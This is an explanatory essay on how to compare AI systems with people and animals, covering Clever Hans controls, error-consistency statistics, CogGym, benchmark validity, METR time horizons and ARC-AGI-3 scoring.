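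Testers can avoid both errors by scoring real people on the same criterion and publishing their failures along with the machine's. They should define an error before they see any answers, and the markers shouldn't know which answers came from people. For example, to find out whether a model's explanations are less honest than a person's, testers could influence the choices of both with a hidden cue and count how often each mentions it.

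A test's results can discredit it as a criterion for human-level intelligence. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which each judge spoke to a person and a machine and had to say which was which. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they picked the actual person only 27% of the time. If human-level intelligence required passing this test, most of the people paired with GPT-4.5 would have lacked it.

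Sometimes a standard above human performance is the right one. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. A hospital, for example, may insist on a program that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. The hospital should call this a safety requirement, because a program that fails it may still be as good as the doctors.

Testers should publish individual failures as well as error rates, because equal rates can have different consequences. If a hundred clerks each misread 2% of the forms they handle, they will mostly misread different ones, and a colleague who checks a form will often notice the mistake. A hundred copies of one program may all misread the same forms, so a second copy would catch very few of the first one's mistakes.

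## What passing or failing a test shows about an ability

Two clerks who each misread 2% of their forms may go wrong for different reasons. One may struggle with certain handwriting, while the other skips lines when she is tired. Equal success rates can also have different causes. A pupil who writes that 15 × 12 is 180 may have multiplied the numbers or copied the answer from a neighbour.

Several mental processes can produce the same behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. Rane and colleagues, in *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, give an example from the 1960s in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the same picture from several. They got more than 90% right, like a person who understood that the pictures should match.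 Further tests showed that they had instead learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in particular cases.

With a bank of 24 pictures, pigeons memorised the right choices, but with banks of up to 768 they learned a general rule. An AI benchmark with few kinds of question may likewise reward memory, even if its makers wanted to test reasoning.

### Clever Hans and the questioner's head

Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found no trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away.

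In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only the horse heard both. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or strange surroundings would affect both equally.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
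|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

A horse that can add and a horse that takes hints should both do well when the questioner knows the answer, so the 29 correct sums don't favour either explanation. Thousands more trials of that kind wouldn't have helped. The two explanations predict different results only when nobody can give the horse a hint.

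These trials showed that Hans needed help, but not what kind. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, and 6% in the 35 in which he certainly didn't. An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, observers couldn't tell whether Hans had seen round them, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans couldn't see. By that count the horse was right more than half the time without seeing anyone, so the faulty control would have supported the wrong conclusion.

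Pfungst found the hint by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without meaning to. Hans failed when Pfungst suppressed these movements, and gave whatever answer Pfungst wanted when he made them deliberately. This evidence is stronger than the failures alone because it shows what Hans was doing instead of adding.

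Hints can also come from bystanders. Hans gave the right weekday for four dates out of 14, and his keeper, who was present, turned out to know those four. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies are still published without proper controls for such cues.

Programs can rely on hints too. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) describes a program that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but relied heavily on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. An equivalent of Pfungst's test would be to show the program harmless growths next to a ruler.

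### Dogs and the distracting container

Hans passed tests of an ability he lacked. Dogs probably know that things continue to exist when out of sight, which is called object permanence, but they have failed a test of it.

In the hardest standard test of object permanence, an experimenter puts a toy in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there and then shows that the container is empty. The toy must be behind the screen, although nobody saw it go there. Children usually pass between 18 and 24 months of age, according to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*. Voudouris and colleagues recount that dogs didn't reliably find the reward, and that early researchers concluded they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the dogs were following the container instead. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that moving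 an object with such a container made dogs do worse even when the object's movements were visible.

That explains the failure but doesn't show that dogs have the ability. For evidence that they do, Voudouris and colleagues rely on later studies that used several independent measures. Dogs also pass easier tests, in which they watch someone hide an object and then move it from one place to another.

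Research on infants followed a similar course. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy beneath a cloth, and inferred that they don't know it is still there. But they may forget the toy, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Other researchers therefore measured where babies looked, as in the experiments on gravity that Firestone describes. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds' Search Performance* describes an experiment in which babies of three and a half months seemed to expect a box hidden behind a rotating screen to stop the screen. But looking is weaker evidence than searching, because a long look shows that something caught the baby's attention, not what the baby knows.

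### Morgan's Canon and the "simple" explanation

Researchers often have two explanations that fit the results and no experiment yet to distinguish them. Morgan's Canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s, then favours the one that involves the lower mental process. In practice, researchers often treat associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect a signal or an action with a reward, as the default explanation.

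The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections that philosophers have raised. One is that people disagree about what counts as simple. Tomasello and Call argued in 2006 that a chimpanzee's grasp of what others see explains many experiments, whereas the supposedly simpler account needs a new learned rule for each. It is also easy to invent an associative explanation after any result, so finding one that fits is weak evidence for it.

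Another objection is that "the animal is only forming associations" needs its own evidence, because it is a claim about how the animal's mind works. It differs from the starting assumption in a statistical test, that a treatment had no effect, which researchers have a procedure for checking against the data. Defenders reply that association is a good first guess because it is common throughout the animal kingdom. But if researchers choose association whenever the evidence is unclear, it will look more common than it is.

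Rane and colleagues present Morgan's canon as a preference for the simplest explanation. According to Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, Morgan rejected simplicity as a criterion. He thought higher faculties evolved from lower ones and should therefore be rarer in nature. That reasoning doesn't carry over to language models, which have no such ancestry. A critic who says a model is only matching patterns may be right, but has to show it, as Pfungst did with the horse Clever Hans.

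If no decisive test is available, the sensible default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Crediting a model with an ability it lacks is the greater worry when deciding whether it may check drug doses, while missing an ability it has is the greater worry when checking whether it could break into a bank's computers.

### Looking at the whole pattern

Taylor and colleagues think much of this difficulty comes from "success testing", which measures only whether the subject solved the problem. Taylor (2015) had already complained in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* that more than a century of success testing had produced much debate and little progress. Taylor and colleagues instead propose signature testing, in which researchers look for the full pattern of errors, limits and biases that a mental process should produce. A signature is any such pattern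 that rules out some explanations, whether many or only a few.

When people see two clouds of dots too briefly to count them, their accuracy in judging which has more depends on the ratio between the numbers. They find 8 against 16 about as easy as 16 against 32, but struggle with 15 against 16. A program that counted every dot would not have this trouble. If it and a person both scored 90% on a mixed set of pictures, their errors would still show that they used different methods.

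Peter Battaglia and colleagues used this kind of evidence in a study of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. They built a program that runs rough physical simulations, and it reproduced both people's correct answers and their illusions and biases. A perfect physics program would judge more towers correctly but would be a worse model of how people judge them.

Machines also have their own characteristic patterns of error. Researchers found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unusual string of words than when it was a common one, even if the tasks were otherwise equivalent. This pattern is unsurprising in a system trained to predict text, but there is no obvious reason to expect it in people.

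### Comparing mistakes question by question

On a test with right and wrong answers, one easily measured signature is whether two systems fail on the same questions. Researchers call this error consistency and calculate it as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Their expected agreement is the share of questions on which they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Kappa (κ) compares their actual agreement with their expected agreement. It is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if the systems succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

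If a person and a machine each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of questions that both get right is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and the share that both get wrong is 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so their expected agreement is 68%.

| Observed agreement | Questions both get wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 |
| 0.92 | 16 | 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75 |

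Suppose two test-takers each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their agreement, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong, is 0.70, they share five mistakes. Chance would give four, so this is no sign of a common method. If their agreement is 0.92, they share 16 mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared agreement with chance in this way for image recognition. Networks of different designs made much the same mistakes, but they agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict.

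A positive κ doesn't prove that two systems work alike, because some questions are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the questions are so easy that both systems get them all right, and each system answers a random 60% of the rest correctly. Both score 80%, and they agree on 76% of the questions, so κ is 0.25 even though their methods may have nothing in common.

The measure's maximum value also falls when one side is much more accurate than the other. If a person gets 80% right and a machine 95%, κ can't exceed about 0.35, even if the person also misses every item the machine misses. Testers should therefore compare the machine's κ with the highest value the two accuracies allow, and with the κ between two people.

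### Five principles and a test of transitive inference

Rane and colleagues propose five principles for testing language models, drawn from research on animals. Testers should use control conditions to try to disprove their own explanations. They should vary the materials to see whether success depends on some detail, and study how a model fails as well as how often. They should distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it, as biologists do when they say meerkats "functionally" teach their pups by bringing them injured prey, without claiming that the adults know what the pups can do. And they should adapt the task to the subject, because a fish's failure to ride a bicycle shows nothing about its intelligence.

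A study of transitive inference applied these principles to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An example of transitive inference is concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C.

| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three or four items in a short chain | 100% |
| Animal names in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
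| Animal names in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Learning by trial and error, with no "bigger than" | 40% |

The last version came from animal research. GPT-4o saw pairs of words, chose one from each pair and was told whether it was right. The seven words had a hidden order, from A to G, and in each pair of neighbours the earlier word was correct. The model learned each of these pairs within three to five trials. Rane and colleagues then showed it new pairs, such as B and F. Each of those words had been right in one earlier pair and wrong in another, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the word that had been right more often. It chose correctly 40% of the time, no better than guessing, which would give 50%.

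Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. They clearly show that its success depended on the wording and materials, but their evidence that it lacked the ability is weaker. Nothing in the training pairs required it to treat the words as one ordered series, so it could have learned six unrelated facts. Animal subjects get no hint of a series either, though they usually train for much longer. The drop to 78% when the items were animals in reverse order is also ambiguous, since people reason less accurately too when a premise contradicts what they know. Calling the drop a machine's failing without testing people would risk anthropofabulation, the mistake of judging machines against an inflated view of human ability.

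The study also shows how a signature of reasoning can mislead. When GPT-4o worked with a longer list, it was more accurate for items that were further apart, so B against F was easier than B against D. Humans, pigeons and macaques show the same effect. But accounts based on simple association can also predict it, so it is weak evidence of reasoning rather than learned preferences. GPT-4o showed the effect in all six versions that used a list, but still failed without the list.

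### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell offers six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The principles build partly on those of Rane and colleagues. She asks testers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, design controls for rival explanations, and vary the questions. She also asks them to investigate how a system reaches its answers, separate performance from competence, and study errors and publish negative results.

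Mitchell illustrates the need for controls with research on infants. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies had no preference. The first team replied that the new puppet show had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. She thinks AI researchers rarely test their findings this persistently.

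Her own group examined how models solve ConceptARC, puzzles in which the solver works out from examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The researchers asked people and three models, including OpenAI's o3, to produce the final grid and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models, so a model could match a person's score while finding the intended rule less often. Some of the models' rules used the number codes for the colours, and people never saw those codes.

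An unintended rule may fit the examples perfectly but fail on new puzzles about the same concept, so the score alone probably overstated the models' understanding. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, the score understated their competence. They did badly, but sometimes produced the right rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they got the size of the grid wrong.

This interpretation assumes that the model used the rule it stated. As evidence, Mitchell reports that the rules nearly always described the grids the models had produced, including the wrong ones. That makes the assumption plausible, though a model could also have worked out the grid in some other way and then written a rule to match.

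### From Animal-AI to CogGym

Some researchers have given machines batteries of tests from psychology. An early one was the Animal-AI Testbed of 2019, which had 300 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional arena, based on experiments with animals. In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues used it to compare AI agents with children aged six to ten. Both groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were better at tasks that required object permanence or a detour. This difference, which a single average would have hidden, is consistent with the agents being able to head for a reward they could see but having trouble with one they couldn't. The result applies to the agents of that time, not to current models.

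The best recent evidence comes from *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which converted 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments ask questions with no correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident. *COGGYM* measures how closely a model's average answers follow people's using R², the squared correlation between the two sets of averages, where 1 means a perfect linear match.

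| Type of experiment | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human reference comes from splitting the participants in half at random, comparing the halves and correcting for their smaller size. This reference may be somewhat too demanding. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new people, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments, so the gap remains but is smaller than in the table.

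R² also does not capture some differences. A model that gave every person 20 more points of blame than human participants did would still score 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the whole spread of answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The best result for text was 0.10, versus 0.05 between groups of people.

Larger models matched people better, but over the two years the fit improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues argue against one possible explanation, that the models have become too good to resemble people. They cite the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, in which people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers resembled theirs. But this is a small sample, and the relationship could reverse on tasks where a model far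 outperforms people.

### What a benchmark's name promises

In 2024, the journal Nature reported in a headline that AI now beat humans at basic tasks. The claim was based on tests with names such as "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". Mitchell replied that surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability doesn't mean surpassing them in that ability. The model may have seen the questions during training, learned from very similar ones or found a shortcut like the ruler. A benchmark score, like an IQ score, may also be weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person.

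Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used the scores of 53 models to check whether the names of 56 benchmarks were accurate. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because they were saturated and four because the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. If the names are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank models in a similar order, and the rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test should be less alike.

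Among tests of reasoning and knowledge, those with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. Desai and colleagues also looked at individual questions, and a statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability predicted its answers about as well as one that gave it separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge. Tests with the same safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly with each other.

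Scoring also mattered. Sharing an answer format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same thing. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely used bias test, ranked models more like a reasoning test. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

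Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities in machines despite these results. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, which could make separate abilities look like one. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general factor. Even so, a company whose model beats the human average on a "reasoning" benchmark can't use the benchmark's name as evidence that reasoning produced the score.

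Ying and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers first state what the ability is, what it is not, and which patterns of behaviour it should produce when conditions change. Researchers could then check for those patterns in people before testing any machine.

### Capable without human errors

If a machine gives the same wrong answers as people to the same questions, that is evidence that it processes the questions in a similar way. The evidence is weaker for a language model than for a crow, because the model has learned from text in which people make these errors and write about them. It could reproduce a famous bias without having whatever causes it in people. Less familiar human errors are therefore better tests. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a model works like a brain, so researchers also need to compare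 internal processes.

A machine that doesn't make human errors probably works differently from people, but it may be just as capable or more so. For example, a pocket calculator doesn't forget to carry digits as people do, but it is still good at arithmetic. The best machines may also make few errors for testers to study. If a machine answered every transitive-inference question correctly, testers couldn't see whether distant items were easier for it, because that pattern consists of mistakes about items that are close together. To find out how the machine worked, they would have to give it problems hard enough to make it fail, or examine its internal workings.

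## Placing people and machines on one scale

A machine's errors can show how it works, but not how far ahead of or behind people it is. A lead of eight points on a hard test may mean more than twenty on an easy one. Researchers have therefore tried to build scales that apply across tests. These scales express a machine's result as a rank among people, as the share of humanity that could match it, as hours of human work, or as a ratio to the number of moves people need. All four work poorly at the top, where a machine does things that few or no people can do.

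### A rank among adults on ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

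Testers would give a machine several private tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some close to the limit of what people can do. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of people the machine outscores on each faculty, producing a profile of ten percentiles.

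According to Burnell and colleagues, a machine below the median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. A machine above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. But they warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full extent of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's best score is hard to quantify.

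Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a strict standard. If the scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between any two faculties, only about one person in eleven would meet it. A machine that doesn't meet this standard may be no more uneven than most people.

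Percentiles also exaggerate some score differences and understate others. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. A machine would need about an eighth of a point to rise from the 50th percentile to the 51st, but 1.4 points to rise from the 98th to the 99th. Once it beats everyone in the sample, it stays at 100% however much it improves.

Sampling error matters most near the top of the scale. If ten people in a sample of 1,000 outscore the machine, it is at the 99th percentile of the sample, but the share of the population that is better than it could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

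The framework's example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in the testing of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so testers would need new tasks, as well as a large human sample, to complete a real profile.

### The share of humanity that would succeed

Romero and colleagues replace the sample of educated adults with everyone alive. They measure how difficult a question is by how few people could answer it:

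*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly under exam conditions. Going up one level divides *p* by the base *B*. With *B* = 10, a question that 2% of people could answer is at level 1.7, and one that 0.1% could answer is at level 3. A machine that can answer level-3 questions does what one person in a thousand can do. That description would still hold if a harder benchmark replaced the current one, because a question's level doesn't depend on which test it appears in.

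Romero and colleagues argue that a scale defined using people can still be used to measure people, although this may look circular. They compare it to taking the average human foot as a unit of length and then using that unit to measure feet.

One proposal is to give each ability its own scale, starting from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. ADeLe describes 18 demands that a question can make, such as attention, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model compares each question with these descriptions and rates each demand from 0 to 5 or above. A short but tricky algebra problem might get a 4 for quantitative reasoning and a 1 for attention. Nobody has to take the test for this step, but the ratings alone don't show how many people could meet each level of demand.

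Romero and colleagues collected human results on five sets of questions. One was from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and another was a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study. None of the groups tested represents the world population, so a language model estimates what percentage of all people would answer each question correctly. The estimate is based on the question, the answer, a description of the people who took the test and the percentage who got it right. If 60% of 15-year-olds solved an equation, for example, the estimate has to allow for adults who have forgotten their algebra and people who never went to school.

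Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on an easier problem. They gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a collection of short reasoning tests, the estimates were wrong by three to four percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's rate unadjusted gave an average error of about seven points.

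On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the models' estimates were off by an average of 12 to 16 points. They correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, whereas the unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment therefore made the estimates worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. Both checks were also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose result the model had to estimate. Romero and colleagues report that errors grew with cultural distance, and they expect better models and more data to reduce them.

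Even small errors in estimating the share of people who could answer a question matter when the question is hard. Raising the estimate from 50% to 53% changes the level by less than 0.03, but raising it from 1% to 4% lowers the level from 2 to 1.4.

ADeLe's original rule of thumb was that success at each level is ten times rarer than at the level below, whatever the ability. Romero and colleagues tested this for each demand by taking the questions in which it was the highest or tied for highest, and plotting estimated rarity against the rated level. The slope of the line gives the base, which is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. The base was about 32 for volume (roughly, the amount of material a question involves), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. A rating of 3 therefore means something quite different from one ability to another. Three steps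 up the scale make success about 130 times rarer for knowledge and about 33,000 times rarer for volume.

For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base came out near 1, so people did about as well on questions with high ratings as on those with low ones. The formula doesn't work in this case because a logarithm to base 1 is undefined. Romero and colleagues suggest lowering those ratings and writing harder questions for the top levels. The slope for social cognition was negative, probably because there were too few difficult examples. Any errors in the language model's estimates of world success rates also affect the bases.

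The scale has a fixed end. There are about 8 billion people, so with base 10 the rarest possible success, by a single person, is at

−log₁₀(1 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9

If nobody can answer a question, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level. One such question might need a slightly better mathematician than any alive and another might need a thousand years of work, but the scale can't rank them. Changing the base renumbers the levels without extending the range. The last level is about 6.6 with base 32 and about 14 with base 5.1, but both refer to the same single person.

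In practice, the measurements stop long before that. A test of 1,000 people can't observe a success rate between zero and 0.1%, so measuring anything above level 3 requires extrapolation or much larger samples. A high level can also reflect how few people have had the chance to learn a skill more than how hard the skill is. An easy question in Icelandic would be above level 4, because fewer than one person in 10,000 can read the language.

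### Hours of human work

The time skilled people take to complete a task is a more familiar unit. The evaluation group METR uses it to calculate a "time horizon" for AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time.

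The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each one, METR needs a human time and the results of several runs by the AI system, usually six. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

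where *p* is the system's probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t*. The number α (alpha) rises with the system's ability, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a system has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The curve predicts success on about 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 37% at four-hour tasks. The system's 80% horizon is 26 minutes. An employer who can't check every result would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon.

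The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a system can work unsupervised. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

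The people whose completion times METR uses had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. But they lacked an employee's background knowledge of each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task in half an hour.

### Horizons longer than the timed tasks

Time horizons have grown very quickly. Nguyen and Fithian give four minutes for GPT-4. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because the test had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses.

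METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When a system solves nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than the tasks themselves, so METR can only estimate it by extending the curve beyond the data. METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

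METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but their human times are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. The first estimate, from 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold per year.

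Timing people on such tasks is expensive. If four professionals each spent 40 hours on a task at an assumed $100 an hour, measuring the human time for that task would cost $16,000, and doing the same for fifty tasks would cost $800,000. Some of the professionals would also fail, so their attempts would give no completion time to include in the average. Even before the update, Nguyen and Fithian found that experts had estimated the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, because measurements were missing or too few people had succeeded.

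*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much the horizons depend on the human times. METR averages only successful attempts, and accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

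The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The rate could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because hard tasks would then look too short relative to easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

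### A doubling is not always the same step

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by fitting a flexible curve to the results. Their curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took a few minutes. Outside that range, it was close to a straight line. It also predicted the results of held-out runs better than METR's curve did.

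Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the growth in hours doesn't directly measure growth in ability.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI progress. To call one model a big leap and the next a small one, we need an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. The percentile scale doesn't, since one extra point of test score can be worth eight percentiles near the median and less than one near the top. Hours at least have a practical meaning, because an employer pays the same for the fortieth hour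 of work as for the first, whether or not the task is harder.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can usually check the answer. Most jobs involve other people, incomplete information, and results that only a person can judge. METR found that AI systems did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. It expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

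The November update was an attempt to include some of this work. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published for AI in their own research work. At 80% reliability, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But the horizons on METR's scale were estimates that extended METR's results using another index of AI ability, not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The companies' data also cover different tasks, with different criteria for success. Still, METR's warning about other kinds of work would lead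 us to expect a gap of this size, and anyone who uses a horizon to forecast when AI will replace researchers has to allow for it.

### Moves compared with a human player

ARC-AGI-3 is the set of unfamiliar games in which GPT-6 Astra matched the median human baseline. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, follows Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The benchmark measures this efficiency by counting the moves a player makes before finishing each level on a first attempt. A player who soon works out the rules uses fewer moves than one who tries buttons at random.

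Let *h* be the human reference for a level and *a* the number of moves the machine made. The level's score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

or zero if the machine didn't finish. The technical paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32. But *VISTA* (2026), which describes the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring, in line with the paper's own statement that a level can score at most 115%.

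Later levels count for more because the first ones are tutorials. In an environment with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5. Here is an invented run in which people needed 20 moves on every level.

| Level | Weight | Machine's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0 |

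The weighted average is 7.51 out of 15, or 50%. Without the cap, level 3 would score 4.00 and the average would be 107%, even though the machine didn't finish the game. The environment's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which is 10/15 here. The benchmark score is the average over all environments, so it can't exceed 100%. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle set that borrows the rule, notes that efficient play on one level can offset inefficient play on another but can't make up for an unsolved level.

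Because the ratio of human to machine moves is squared, a machine that needs twice as many moves as the human reference earns 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation stops a machine after five times the human median number of moves, when finishing the level would earn 4%. It considers the cutoff's effect on scores negligible. But the levels come in sequence, so a machine stopped on an early level also loses any chance of points on the later levels, which count for more.

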